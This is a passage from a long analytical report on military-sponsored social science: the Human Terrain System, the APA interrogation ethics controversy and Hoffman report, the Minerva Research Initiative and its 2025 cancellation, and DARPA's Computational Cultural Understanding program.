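The second report is harsher than the first but does not contradict it. The commission had asked for each role to be judged separately, and in 2009 it judged one role after examining it closely. It still left room for other work with the military. Its finding would also hold under Green's reforms. The Army could have submitted the studies to an outside review board, but better management would not have removed the war or the brigade's need for targets. According to the website of the documentary film Human Terrain, the commission recommended that the AAA tell job seekers plainly that HTS was incompatible with the discipline's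 ethics.

### The case for the teams

The best argument for HTS is that the soldiers were already there. A brigade that does not understand a valley will still patrol it, arrest people and call in air strikes, and its ignorance will get people killed. If an anthropologist can show the commander that a land dispute is behind the shooting, the commander may be able to end it without a raid. On this view, a scholar who stays away avoids complicity but leaves villagers in more danger. The commission's first report acknowledged that direct work with troops might reduce conflict, and that European anthropologists had helped peacekeepers in this way.

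Officers in the field made the same argument from experience. History News Network's *Anthropologists Win Plaudits From U.S. Military in Afghanistan* reports that military officials told the New York Times the teams eased tensions and reduced the use of lethal force. Colonel Martin Schweitzer, who commanded the first team's brigade, said the brigade's combat operations had fallen by 60 percent since the team arrived. In 2008, Secretary of Defense Robert Gates cited job training for widows as a less violent way to pursue the military's aims. Montgomery McFate, the anthropologist who advised the program, said "we're really anthropologizing the military" in response to the charge that it militarized anthropology.

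Schweitzer's figure is the most striking, but it is not enough to establish what the team achieved, because it compares one brigade before and after the team arrived, and the season, the enemy and the brigade's tactics could all have changed in those months. To isolate the teams' effect, the Army would have needed to compare brigades that had teams with similar brigades that didn't, ideally after choosing at random which brigades got one first. Random assignment was feasible while requests outnumbered teams, and it would not have made any more brigades wait.

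The surveys of commanders are better evidence, but they suggest only that officers valued the teams' advice, at least in the later years. Green reports that officers who answered internal surveys in 2014 almost uniformly found the teams' products relevant and helpful to their decisions. SOFREP's *Army Shuts Down Human Terrain System* says 95 percent of surveyed commanders found the program useful, but doesn't describe the survey. Army Secretary John McHugh also called the program's information "actionable and useful for decision-making", according to USA Today. The surveys cannot show that the advice was correct or that fewer people died because of it, and they did not include villagers.

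Some of the evaluation also came from people with a stake in the program. The consulting firm NSI states in *Human Terrain System (HTS)* that it advised the program's manager, oversaw development of its software, and collected and analyzed data for its evaluation. NSI may have done this honestly, but it had helped to shape the work being assessed. Green concedes that no verifiable metrics survive from 2008 for comparison. The foreword to Sims's study likewise refers to the absence of a strong empirical record, and this seems the right conclusion after more than seven years of spending. Some teams probably prevented harm, but nobody can tell how often, or whether they prevented more than they caused.

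### Criticism from inside the military

Ben Connable, a major in the US Marine Corps, thought HTS was bad for the military. He agreed with its founders that troops had gone into Iraq and Afghanistan with very poor cultural training and that military intelligence had neglected culture. But in *All our eggs in a broken basket* (Connable, 2009), he argued that the military should instead improve training and education across the whole force. He saw HTS as a quick fix relying on outside experts, and thought its great expense threatened the slower programs that would build lasting knowledge among soldiers. If the Pentagon did not change course, he expected the next war to begin with the same failures.

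Fawcett thought HTS adequately met the immediate need, but he agreed with Connable that the Army had to raise the cultural competence of all its troops. They differed mainly over whether the teams would help or hinder that. Connable had the stronger point about money, since a brigade that relies on a hired expert loses the expertise when the contract ends, while a trained officer takes it to the next posting. But training would take years, and a commander in Khost in 2007 needed advice that month.

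His proposal would also have eased some of the anthropologists' objections, though that was not his purpose. Officers who learned about Afghan society in a classroom would not have to ask villagers to take part in research. They could still use that knowledge to choose targets, but they would not have learned it by presenting a military interview as scholarship.

The journalist Vanessa Gezari wrote in 2013 that the military badly needed what HTS tried to offer, but that the program came too late and "alienated too many anthropologists" (quoted in Vanden Brook, *System failure*, 2013). The ethical dispute thus became a practical problem, because it discouraged some of the people best qualified to do the work.

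### New principles and the end of the program

In February 2009 the AAA's members approved a revised code that restored part of the 1971 rule on secrecy. The code barred anthropologists from working clandestinely or misrepresenting their sponsor. It also barred them from withholding results from the people they had studied if they shared those results with others, with exceptions mainly to protect the people concerned. Under this rule, an HTS team would have had to offer a village the findings it gave the brigade, which few wartime commanders could have allowed.

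The AAA replaced that code in November 2012 with a shorter statement of principles, beginning with the duty to do no harm. The statement describes compartmented research, in which each researcher sees only part of a project, as ethically problematic. An anthropologist who does not know the purpose of the whole project cannot explain it to participants, so they cannot give informed consent. The commission had made the same argument in 2007.

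These changes restored some of what the AAA had given up by 1990, and a junior anthropologist could again cite its principles when refusing secret work. The association did not bring back hearings or penalties. Its principles also did not bind the political scientists, reservists and contractors whom HTS employed, so the Army could continue the program without the AAA's approval.

The program continued after most of the American troops it was meant to help had withdrawn. In 2015 the Army announced that it had ended HTS in 2014 because units in the field no longer needed its teams. In March 2016 Vanden Brook reported that this announcement had misled Congress, and that the Army had changed the program's emphasis, kept it running and was preparing to expand it. He cited a congressman, a defense official and Army documents.

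## Did the American Psychological Association bend its ethics rules for the military?

Few anthropologists worked for the Army, so the AAA could condemn the Human Terrain System with little harm to its members. The American Psychological Association (APA) had more to lose, because the Department of Defense employed many psychologists and had supported their discipline for decades. In 2005 the APA issued rules for psychologists who helped interrogate prisoners. Ten years later, a law firm hired by the APA concluded that APA officials had kept those rules loose to please the department. Several of the people the firm blamed deny this. They sued for defamation in 2017, and in 2026 the courts were still dealing with procedural questions. Although the case concerns prisoners rather than populations, it tests whether a professional body can set rules for a patron its members depend on.

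### The 2005 task force

*Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (Hoffman, Carter et al., 2015) describes how psychologists became involved in interrogations. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorized the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, stress positions and sleep deprivation. The Secretary of Defense approved similar techniques for the military, but not waterboarding. James Mitchell, a psychologist under contract to the CIA, later described on television how he decided how long to pour water over a prisoner's face. At Guantanamo Bay, military psychologists advised interrogators as members of behavioral science consultation teams.

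A psychologist's advice might also protect the interrogator from prosecution, as well as the prisoner from injury. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers wrote that pain amounted to torture only if it was as severe as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure, and that mental harm had to last for months or years. They said the interrogator also had to intend the harm, and could show a lack of intent by "consulting with experts". The department withdrew the main memo in 2004, but anyone who had read it knew how narrowly government lawyers could define torture.

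In February 2005 the APA's board asked a task force to consider whether the ethics code gave enough guidance on national security work. The group, known as PENS, met for three days that June. Six of its nine voting members had worked for the military or intelligence agencies. They included Morgan Banks, an Army special operations psychologist; Larry James, who had served at Guantanamo; and Scott Shumate, a former CIA official who ran behavioral science at a Pentagon counterintelligence agency. Stephen Behnke, the APA's ethics director, wrote most of the report during the meeting.

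The American Psychological Association's *Report of the Presidential Task Force on Psychological Ethics and National Security* (2005) sets out twelve statements. Under these, psychologists must not take part in torture or other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment, or train anyone in it, and must report it to the authorities. They may advise interrogators, but should not also act as the prisoner's health care provider. They may see a prisoner's medical record, but may not use it in ways that harm the prisoner's safety and well-being.

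These rules were stricter than many critics acknowledged, but they did not name any forbidden techniques or specify who would decide what counted as cruel or degrading. Some members wanted to add international human rights standards to the ethics code, while others thought American law should be the guide, and the group did not settle the question. A psychologist who could not resolve a conflict between ethics and the law was free to disobey the law or follow it. A psychologist at Guantanamo could therefore comply with the rules by relying on the government's interpretation of the law.

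The members agreed that psychologists need not always fully disclose the nature and purpose of their work, but disagreed about how far psychologists could disguise it from the people they dealt with. They also recommended research on how people from different cultures respond to particular methods of gathering information, and on what counts as degrading treatment. Like a survey of values, such research is dual-use, because an interrogator who knows what people from a prisoner's culture find degrading can avoid or exploit it.

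Less than a week after the task force finished, the board adopted the report as policy in an emergency session. An APA press release then announced that the Council of Representatives, the association's governing body, had endorsed the report. *APA Interrogation Policies*, a critical history of the episode, lists that release among several inaccurate accounts of how the report became policy.

### What the investigators found

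The APA hired David Hoffman of the law firm Sidley Austin to investigate in November 2014, after the journalist James Risen published a book on the war on terror. The book drew on the emails of the late Scott Gerwehr, a RAND analyst and CIA contractor. Six lawyers reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people in nearly eight months. They could not compel testimony and had no security clearance, and some witnesses refused to speak to them. They warned that their account of government officials' actions and motives might be incomplete.

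Their report ran to 542 pages, according to *Professionalism and Conflicting Interests* (Patel and Elkin, 2015). The investigators concluded that key APA officials, above all Behnke, had colluded with Defense Department officials to issue "loose, high-level ethical guidelines" (quoted in Sutton, 2015, *Torture report 'will help define the meaning of psychology'*). They said the guidelines restricted psychologists no more than the department's existing rules did. They found little evidence that APA officials knew of an abusive interrogation program, but thought the officials had strong reasons to suspect abuse and avoided finding out more.

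According to the investigators, the APA's main motive was to win the favor of the Defense Department, which employed many psychologists and provided grants and contracts. APA officials also wanted good publicity and room for the profession to grow. Social Science Space (2015) quotes the report's conclusion that the APA chose its "ethics policy based on its goals of helping" the department. This could happen without bribery because APA officials could believe they were serving their members.

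The investigators also found a conflict of interest in how the APA chose the task force. Russ Newman, who ran the APA's directorate for practising psychologists, helped plan the task force and sat in on its meeting. His wife, Debra Dunivin, was an Army psychologist who had worked at Guantanamo, and the investigators concluded that she had influenced the choice of members. Geoffrey Mumford, the APA's director of science policy, tried to raise the conflict beforehand, without success.

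Critics often cite an email that Mumford sent in July 2005 to Kirk Hubbard, who had been a senior behavioral scientist at the CIA. *All the President's Psychologists* (2015), a report by opponents of the APA's policy, reproduces the email, in which Mumford said that "very carefully selected Task Force members" had represented Hubbard's views well. The email is weak evidence of a plan, since it was a courteous note of thanks. The wording of the rules is stronger evidence of influence. Truthout's *Safe, Legal, Ethical, and Effective* points out that the four adjectives in its title described the consultants' mission in the military's operating procedures for Guantanamo. The task force used the same four, in the same order, to describe what psychologists' work should be.

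According to Hoffman and his team, APA and Defense Department officials kept working together after 2005, secretly coordinating public statements and trying to steer the council's votes. Behnke became a paid contractor who helped train psychologists for interrogation work while still running the office that handled ethics complaints. The investigators concluded that the APA had mishandled complaints against prominent national security psychologists.

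The APA accepted the findings when it released the report in July 2015. Susan McDaniel, a member of the committee that had overseen the review, spoke of "previously unknown and troubling instances of collusion" in a press release, which the blog 1boringoldman copied in its post *guild interests…* (2015). Nadine Kaslow, another member, told Psychiatric News that she felt "genuinely apologetic", including for the APA's failure to listen to its critics. Behnke left the association that month.

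### The reply of the accused

Banks said he had worked to prevent abuse. According to the Society for Military Psychology's *Hoffman Report*, he asked whether Hoffman's report was too much a "prosecutor's argument to the grand jury", meaning that it presented only the case against him and his colleagues. The accused psychologists argue that the military had already adopted policies against abusive interrogation by 2005, and that Hoffman ignored or misread them. If they are right, the APA did not weaken its rules by bringing them into line with military policy.

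This is a serious objection to the word "loose", and it is harder to dismiss because the investigators had limited access to government records. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about independence. The military could change its policy whenever it wished, which is when psychologists would most need an outside standard. A professional body that adopts its patron's current rules, even good ones, does not give its members that standard.

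Five people sued the APA, Hoffman and his firm in Washington in 2017: Banks, Dunivin, James, Newman and Behnke (American Psychological Association, 2024). The trial court dismissed the case under a local law against lawsuits meant to silence public debate. The law requires plaintiffs to produce early evidence that their claim is likely to succeed, usually before they can demand documents from the other side (Zuckerman Spaeder, *D.C. High Court Upholds the District's Anti-SLAPP Act*). Banks, Dunivin and James appealed.

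*Banks v. Hoffman* (2023), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, gives a timeline of the appeal. A panel of judges ruled for the psychologists in 2023, but the full court set that decision aside and in November 2025 unanimously upheld the law. On 15 May 2026 a panel again reversed the dismissal and sent the case back for the two sides to gather evidence. The defendants then asked the full court to rehear the case.

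The panel focused on a March 2005 guidance document for psychologists and held that a reasonable juror could read it as contradicting Hoffman's report. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2026), which supports the defendants, objects that the document is ambiguous and that an honest misreading is not defamation of a public official. Under American law, a public official must prove that the publisher knew a statement was false or seriously doubted its truth. The panel did not decide whether the psychologists are public officials.

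None of these rulings decided whether the report is true, and a final judgment might not either. If the psychologists have to meet the higher standard, they could show that Hoffman made mistakes and still lose if he believed what he wrote.

Hoffman, Carter and colleagues' revised *Independent Review Report* (2015) came out that September. The psychologists complain that the APA and the firm have refused to retract the accusations. The APA was still defending itself in court in 2026.

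### The ban of 2015

The APA had begun to abandon the 2005 policy before Hoffman reported. In a 2008 referendum, its members voted that psychologists should not work where the authorities held people in violation of international law, unless they worked for the prisoners or an independent human rights body. The council withdrew the task force's report in 2013.

In August 2015, a month after Hoffman's report, the council voted 157 to 1 for a much clearer rule, with James, by then a council member, opposed. Under the rule, psychologists may not conduct, supervise, attend or assist any national security interrogation for a military or intelligence agency or its contractors, or advise on conditions of confinement that could make such an interrogation easier. The ban does not cover ordinary police interrogations inside the United States. At sites that violate international law, psychologists may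 treat soldiers, but they may help prisoners only if they work directly for the prisoners or for an independent human rights body.

Because of the rule, the military withdrew psychologists from work with detainees at Guantanamo by the end of the year. In January 2016 Brad Carson, a senior Pentagon official, wrote to the APA asking it to reconsider its blanket prohibition. The Society for Military Psychology, an APA division, published the letter on its website.

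In August 2018, the council voted down a narrower proposal that would have let military psychologists treat prisoners at sites such as Guantanamo without taking part in interrogation. Supporters argued that the ban deprived prisoners of mental health care, while opponents doubted that a prisoner could trust a therapist who answered to the camp's commanders. The supporters' concern about care was reasonable, and even the 2005 rules had tried to keep care separate from interrogation, but a prisoner has no way to check whether the two are separate.

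### How to check a rule-making body

Anyone can check who chose the people who wrote a set of rules and who pays them, even though Hoffman's critics and supporters may never agree about motives. Six of the nine voting members of the 2005 task force came from the national security side, and an Army psychologist whose own work the rules would govern had a say in choosing the members. The AAA's commission, by contrast, included both critics of military work and anthropologists employed by the military, and it published its reasoning at length. A body that writes such rules needs some members who know the work, but they should not hold a majority of the votes.

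Published ethics rules should disclose the interests of the people who wrote them. The 2005 report does not name the task force's members or their employers. A page listing jobs, contracts and close relatives in the department would have revealed the Newman and Dunivin connection to every reader. Disclosure lets readers allow for a group's imbalance, though it does not correct it. APA Division 56 (2023), the association's trauma psychology division, acknowledged in its own task force report on interrogation that the group had too few members with direct military experience.

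People outside the group also need the power to return the rules for revision. The 2005 task force voted seven to one, with one abstention, to keep its deliberations private except for its report and joint public statements. The board adopted the rules within days. The task force had asked for a companion document with examples, which might have shown what the rules meant in practice, but the APA never produced it. A few months of public comment and a recorded council vote would have given critics a chance to ask which techniques the rules prohibited.

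A reader can also check the finished rules by counting how many practices they forbid that the sponsor's own policy permits. By Hoffman's account, the 2005 rules forbade none, though the accused would say that the military had already forbidden the worst practices. In 2015 the council prohibited a whole role that the Defense Department wanted psychologists to fill. One association's change after a scandal cannot prove that a more independent body will write stricter rules, but the same comparison would work for any discipline with a powerful sponsor.

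Hoffman's review meets some of these conditions better than the task force did. The APA chose and paid the firm, which is a fair reason to be suspicious. But the lawyers published the limits of their review and a list of the people they interviewed, and the accused could challenge them in public and in court. The lawyers could reconstruct the 2005 meeting in such detail largely because APA staff had chosen to keep old emails and because Jean Maria Arrigo, a task force member from outside the military, had placed papers from the task force in a university archive.

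## Did open, peer-reviewed funding answer the critics?

The Minerva Research Initiative was the Pentagon's most deliberate attempt to fund social science without another scandal. From 2008 it funded unclassified university research that scholars were free to publish, and outside academics helped judge the proposals. This answered the old complaints about secrecy, and the research was better than some critics had feared. But officials still chose the topics, and in March 2025 they ended the program and stopped projects that had years left to run.

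### Gates's offer

Secretary of Defense Robert Gates announced the program on 14 April 2008, in a speech to the Association of American Universities. He had been president of Texas A&M University and knew the history that could work against the program. Less than six months earlier, the American Anthropological Association (AAA) had condemned the Human Terrain System. Gates told the universities that "we must again embrace eggheads and ideas", according to the Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap*.

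The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Minerva Research Initiative* (2020), a review that the Department of Defense commissioned, contains a longer extract, in which Gates promised "complete openness and rigid adherence to academic freedom and integrity". He even ruled out the label "sensitive but unclassified", which officials use to restrict documents that are not secret. He also said he wanted a range of views, including criticism of the department, because the government had made too many mistakes in countries it had not tried to understand.

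Minerva avoided several features of the older programs. The Army had founded SORO, the office behind Project Camelot, and SORO's staff could read classified reports. Minerva's money went to universities in the United States or abroad, and researchers of any nationality could apply. The department published a list of broad topics each year, but scholars could propose others. Minerva researchers didn't travel with a brigade or report to its commander. Some of the military research offices that managed the grants required human-subjects reviews by both the university's board and their own. A typical Minerva project would have complied even with the AAA's strict 1971 rule against secret research.

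Openness could not meet every objection, however. Johan Galtung had refused an open invitation to join Camelot.

Minerva's budget was about $20 million to $22 million in most years, which was small for the Pentagon but large for the disciplines it was meant to attract. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, the world's biggest funder of anthropology, gave out about $5 million a year at the time.

### The AAA's letter and the civilian track

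The AAA replied within weeks. In May 2008 its president, Setha Low, wrote to the White House budget office, asking it to move the program's money and management to civilian agencies, and suggested the National Science Foundation (NSF), the National Institutes of Health and the National Endowment for the Humanities. According to the American Anthropological Association's *AAA Responds to Proposed Minerva Consortium* (2008), Low supported the program's mission of using research to reduce armed conflict. Her main argument was that the civilian agencies had spent decades building up a body of respected peer reviewers and the Defense Department had not. She warned that the department might fund scholars who did not know the standards of their disciplines and fail to attract some of the key experts.

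This complaint was much milder than the AAA's statement on the Human Terrain System, and close to Representative Donald Fraser's view of Camelot in 1965.

The department partly accommodated the AAA. In 2008 it agreed with the NSF to run a joint competition, in which the two would write the call for proposals, pick reviewers and select winners together. This led to 18 grants in 2010. The joint competition offered $8 million, while a separate one run by the department alone offered $50 million over five years, so the joint competition accounted for about 14 percent of the money on offer.

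The joint track ended after one round because, according to the National Academies committee, the two agencies' different ways of awarding and managing grants proved too hard to combine. The department then ran the competitions alone.

The AAA's fear about quality was reasonable in 2008, but later evidence does not support it. By 2018 each program manager was recruiting four or five reviewers for a panel, typically including some outside academics and at least one member of the department's staff, whereas NSF panels consist mainly of academics. The committee found that Minerva research had appeared in top journals and tended to be well cited, though it warned that such measures of quality have serious limits.

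Peer-review panels ranked the proposals, but officials from the Secretary's office and the military research offices then met to decide which ones to fund, according to the National Academies committee. The 2018 call gave equal weight to scientific merit and relevance to the department, but staff said they considered policy relevance only after merit, and might use it to choose between two equally good proposals. On either account, outside academics could keep weak research out but could not decide the program's purpose.

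A British case had already shown that using a civilian funder may not be enough to satisfy critics. In 2006 the Economic and Social Research Council, the country's main public funder of social science, planned a program on countering radicalisation with the Foreign Office. The council would have handled the grants, worth about £1.3 million, but the ministry had helped set the research question. Anthropologists objected that people abroad would take them for intelligence gatherers, which could endanger both the researchers and anyone who talked to them. The council withdrew the program that autumn and issued a revised version the next year, with a broader question and the Foreign Office still among the funders. Even if Washington had done everything Low asked, critics could have raised the same objection, because the Defense Department would still have wanted answers about terrorism and Islam.

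### Who would apply?

The Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit, hosted the fullest debate on Minerva. The anthropologist Catherine Lutz, one of the sharpest critics there, thought that changes to secrecy rules or peer review could not fix the program because the Pentagon's business was the use of force.

Lutz first objected to the questions the department asked. It had requested research on Chinese military technology, terrorist organizations, ideological trends within Islam, and documents that American forces had taken from Iraq despite the Iraqi government's protest. Lutz thought that linking Islam with violence in a call for research was a political act. The joint call with the NSF used broader wording that included other religions, but by then everyone knew what the department wanted. The Pentagon also had a say in who sat on the NSF's panels, and grant winners had to attend meetings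 in Washington meant to turn them into "a community of security science researchers".

To test the promise of openness, Lutz imagined a scholar who answers the call for research on the Chinese military by proposing to study whether the American build-up on Guam has led China to spend more on weapons. The proposal would be on topic and might be excellent, but she doubted that it would be funded. If it were, she doubted that any administration would leave Guam because of the findings.

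Her second argument was that Pentagon money would militarize whole fields, as she thought it had in physics and engineering. She also criticized some universities for first responding that anyone who disliked the program need not apply, and that colleagues who took Pentagon money would leave more of the other funds for everyone else. Lutz blamed such replies partly on the universities' desire for grants. Refusals affect the program as a whole, even if the replies sound fair to individuals. If the scholars most critical of the military stay away, reviewers can choose only among the rest, and the department will end up with a narrower range of opinion than exists in the universities, even if every proposal gets an honest review. Low had raised a similar problem when she warned that key experts might not come forward, though she attributed it to unfamiliarity with the department's procedures.

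Defenders replied that ignorance had done more damage than scholarship could. Andrew Exum, a former Army officer, wrote after Gates's speech that the United States needed regional experts and linguists to best protect innocent people during its operations abroad. Lutz summarizes the case made by others, who hoped that good research would correct badly informed policies and strengthen the officials who preferred persuasion to force. Some expected scholars to use their applications to reframe the department's questions. Karl Deutsch had defended the Cambridge Project in much the same way in 1969.

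The defenders are right that the military will act even without scholars' advice. But their hopes for the program depend on critics taking part, so refusals weaken their case more than the opponents' case. If the department hears mainly from scholars who already accept its view of the world, it will get better facts but few corrections to that view.

The record is consistent with the worry about who applied, but does not prove it. The National Academies committee listed 102 principal investigators, the scholars in charge of each project, by discipline. Fifty-three were political scientists, 11 were psychologists and only six came from a group of fields that included anthropology, demography, criminology and geography. Anthropologists may have stayed away on principle, as many had from the Human Terrain System, or because topics such as deterrence suited political scientists better. Distinguishing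 between these explanations would require asking the people who did not apply.

### What the evaluation could measure

In 2017 the department asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to assess Minerva's first decade. The committee interviewed 14 current and former officials, attended the annual conference of grantees, met outside experts and surveyed university research offices. Its best-known results come from a survey of the grantees themselves. Between August and October 2018 a polling organization at the University of Chicago wrote to all 102 principal investigators, and 76 completed the questionnaire. The National Academies committee reported their views on what the program had done:

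| Effect of Minerva on | Positive | None | Unable to say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue between the department and social scientists | 87% | 5% | 8% |
| Number of researchers interested in national security | 82% | 8% | 11% |
| Collaboration among researchers on security topics | 76% | 11% | 13% |

Nobody reported a negative effect on any of the three. Of the 76 respondents, 66 (87 percent) saw more dialogue. Even if every investigator who did not complete the survey had disagreed, that would still be about 65 percent of the full group.

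The survey went only to grant recipients, who had chosen to apply and whom the department had selected. Of these, 38 percent had since received more Minerva funding for related work. Recipients' favorable views may reflect the program's quality, but they may also reflect this selection and the funding they received. Among the 41 who had also held NSF grants, 54 percent were more satisfied with how Minerva selected research topics than with how NSF did, and 10 percent were less satisfied. That is to be expected, since scholars who disliked Minerva's topics had little reason to apply.

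The survey cannot show whether these 76 people would have studied security anyway with other funding. The National Academies committee acknowledged this limit and concluded that the data did not allow an estimate of Minerva's impact. A comparison group would have helped, but the committee considered building one from similar scholars and decided that it could not do so rigorously. The department's confidentiality policies also kept the committee from surveying rejected applicants, and it did not survey security researchers who had never applied. Those two groups could have provided the most evidence on whether the program was turning critics away.

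The department could have better measured the effect of a grant in 2018, when it received 52 full proposals, by drawing lots among those that reviewers rated about equally. The committee could then have followed winners and losers for several years and compared what they studied and whom they worked with. This comparison would not have shown whether the research was independent. That would require examining whether proposals like the one on Guam failed more often than equally good ones, and whether grantees softened conclusions that the department would not like. The survey had no question about pressure on findings, so the absence of such reports is not evidence of independence.

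An open question about the difficulties of security research drew more revealing answers, though from few people. In the survey results published by the National Academies, 12 percent mentioned criticism from colleagues over defense funding. The committee inferred that such concerns were not widespread. That was evidently true among grantees, but the scholars who cared most about the criticism would have avoided the program. Another 7 percent, about five people, said that some research subjects were reluctant to work with an American or with someone the Defense Department was paying. This was an obstacle for the researchers, but it also suggests that at least some of the people they approached knew about the sponsor and felt free to refuse, as informed consent requires.

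The committee also found that the department had no complete list of its own grants. Three military research offices kept separate records, and the committee could obtain annual or final reports for only about half of the projects. It compiled its own list from public records but was never sure that it had found everything. Individual scholars could publish, as Gates had promised, but an outsider would have struggled to find out what the department was learning about a given country. Minerva's central office consisted of one deputy director, so these gaps look more like the result of understaffing than deliberate concealment of the kind that followed Camelot.

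The committee judged that Minerva had made meaningful contributions to research on national security, and it recommended a searchable public database and a stable staff. Its verdict on the scholarship is fair but does little to settle the 2008 dispute.

### The cut that failed

The department tried to close the program the same year the evaluation came out. Secretary of Defense Mark Esper had ordered a spending review that led to more than $5 billion in proposed cuts for fiscal 2021, including Minerva. *Administration Plans to Eliminate DOD Social Science Research Program*, a notice from the Consortium of Social Science Associations, explains why the program was easy to cut. Congress had never given Minerva its own budget line, so the department paid for it from general research accounts and could end it unless Congress intervened. Officials planned to stop some existing grants early and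 make no new ones on most topics.

A spokesman told Inside Higher Ed that the question was whether a dollar spent on Minerva did more for military capability than a dollar spent elsewhere, not whether Minerva was "a good effort". A favourable evaluation of the research did not address that question. According to WGBH's *As the War on Terror Winds Down, the Pentagon Cuts Social Science* (2020), critics of the program said it had never quite delivered, while others worried that the Pentagon was giving up outside advice to buy weapons.

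The department continued to make Minerva awards. Social Science Space's *Latest Defense Department Minerva Grants Look at AI, Misinformation, Climate* (2023) reported that the program had around $20 million in funding and had at times seemed under threat.

### The cancellation of 2025

On 7 March 2025 the Department of Defense announced that the Secretary's research office was "scrapping its social science research portfolio". It would discontinue 91 studies and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. In *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research* (2025), officials said that research had to meet pressing needs for advanced military capabilities, and they named hypersonic weapons and AI systems for battlefield awareness as better uses of the money. Nicholas Evans, an affected grantee, wrote in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (2025) that Minerva had grown out of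 the failures of 9/11 and was now closed entirely.

The figure of 91 probably includes grants from outside Minerva. One of the ten studies the department named as examples was "Democracy Quest", which librarians at Free Government Information could not find among Minerva's projects. The Department of Defense (2025) later released a list of the terminated awards, which shows Democracy Quest as a $5.7 million grant to Indiana University from a separate education program. Other awards on the list funded civics teaching and support for engineering students transferring from two-year to four-year colleges.

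Most of the terminated awards came from Minerva, and several concerned values or AI. The University of Oxford had a $2.1 million grant to compare the effects of cognitive biases and cultural values in hostile influence campaigns on social media. Researchers at the University of Utah and the National Defense University were studying the ethics of AI design in different cultures. Duke University had $3.5 million for randomized trials on the impact of generative AI, which were due to run until 2029. The Oxford study is a good example of dual use, because a finding about which values make people easier to mislead can help both those who protect an audience and those who want to deceive it, and open publication makes the finding available to both groups.

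In 2008 Lutz contrasted the Pentagon's topics with the problems that anthropologists would put first, among them global warming, hunger and refugees. By 2025 Minerva was funding studies of climate hazards in the Sahel, food and instability in Africa, and migration from Central America, so its topics had come much closer to hers than she expected. But hardly any of the titles on the list suggest a study of how American forces themselves behave. This is the kind of gap she predicted with her Guam example, though titles are a rough guide, and a study of war termination could be highly critical.

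The department then gave migration, climate and "social trends" as examples of research it no longer wanted. Defenders can point out that the program had for years funded research well outside a narrow military agenda. Critics can answer that this freedom depended on the sponsor, which withdrew it when its leaders changed. The critics have the stronger argument about control, because peer review did not protect grants that reviewers had already approved. But the episode also hurt their cause, since the research the department dropped included much that they had accused it of neglecting.

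Like the Defense Department, the National Institutes of Health made such cuts, cancelling at least a dozen projects on misinformation or conspiracy theories, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025). Funding from a civilian agency might therefore not have protected Minerva's studies of the same subjects.

### No replacement so far

The department does not appear to have announced a successor by late 2026. Scholars also cannot count on the NSF, the agency that Low recommended first. In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the White House proposed eliminating the agency's directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences. In April, COSSA (2026) cited reports that the NSF planned to close the directorate that year, against instructions from Congress, and asked legislators to intervene. In August, Social Science Space still described the directorate as "embattled".

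If the directorate closes, civilian federal money for social science will again be scarce, as it was in the 1950s. The 2025 cuts affected the portfolio of the Secretary's office. The Navy and the Air Force have their own basic research programs, and DARPA has a separate budget, so defense funding for research on what people believe and value did not end with Minerva.

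## How does the military model a population's norms and opinions today?

While Minerva paid scholars to study foreign societies, DARPA funded software that could do part of that work. Its Computational Cultural Understanding program (CCU), announced in 2021 and since completed, developed systems that find social norms in recorded conversations and advise soldiers during live ones. DARPA had outside evaluators test the norm-finding systems against human judgment. Defense contractors are also building simulated populations, sets of software agents that each have the traits of some kind of person, to forecast how an audience will react to a message. Much less evidence supports these simulations, but their builders offer them for planning influence operations, which try to change what a chosen audience believes or does.

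### What DARPA asked for

American troops abroad often depend on interpreters, who need long training and are not always available. Machine translation doesn't provide the advice an interpreter can give, such as a warning that a blunt request has caused offence. When DARPA (2021) announced its Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU) program, the program's manager, William Corvey, said that AI had to draw on "deep social and cultural understanding" to help people communicate. In a briefing for applicants, Corvey (2021) named two groups of users. Foot soldiers would get advice during negotiations, and staff would use the software to plan missions and analyze how allies and adversaries communicate.

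DARPA's 2021 solicitation, *Computational Cultural Understanding (CCU)*, set four research topics: finding norms automatically, recognizing emotion across cultures, detecting changes in a conversation that signal trouble, and assisting dialogue. The software was meant to work with little or no training data from the local culture, because a crisis may break out where nobody has collected any.

DARPA described cultural understanding as central to civil affairs and to military information support operations, the current name for psychological operations. It also called cultural understanding critical to information operations, which it said increasingly involve "cognitive-emotional conflict", where "feelings are targeted, as well as ideas". DARPA's public program page, *CCU*, keeps the reference to information support operations but omits the sentence about targeting feelings. SORO had likewise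 described Camelot differently to scholars and to officers, but both of DARPA's texts are public, so a university group thinking of applying could read the blunter one.

All the research was unclassified, although DARPA expected that later work to put the software into use might involve classified data. It expected some teams to publish freely and others to need its permission. SRI International, a California research institute, received one of the larger awards, a three-year, $10 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA picks SRI International to develop natural language computer processing* (2022).

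### The data and the tests

DARPA planned to collect about 50,000 conversations in each language. Three quarters were to be videos of at least five minutes, or more than 3,000 hours of video per language. Annotators would label only a fifth of the material, so that teams would have to find norms in the rest without labels. In answers to applicants' questions, DARPA said some of the later languages would be surprises, with no data released before the test.

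The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian federal agency, designed the scoring. For the last evaluation, in January 2025, Tong, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Cultural Understanding Program Evaluation Plan for Eval3*, listed six languages: Mandarin, Spanish, Russian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish. They set the following tasks:

| Task | What the system had to produce | How evaluators judged it |
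|---|---|---|
| Norm discovery | The start and end of each instance, and whether the speaker followed or broke the norm | Human assessors checked a sample |
| Emotion recognition | Pleasantness and intensity on scales from 1 to 1,000, and any of eight emotions | Comparison with three annotators |
| Change detection | The moment when a shift could affect the outcome, with its direction and strength | Human assessors checked a sample; on a small annotated set, the answer had to fall within 10 seconds or 100 characters |
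| Dialogue assistance | Live advice to a person who doesn't speak the language | Observers rated how far the speakers completed their task |

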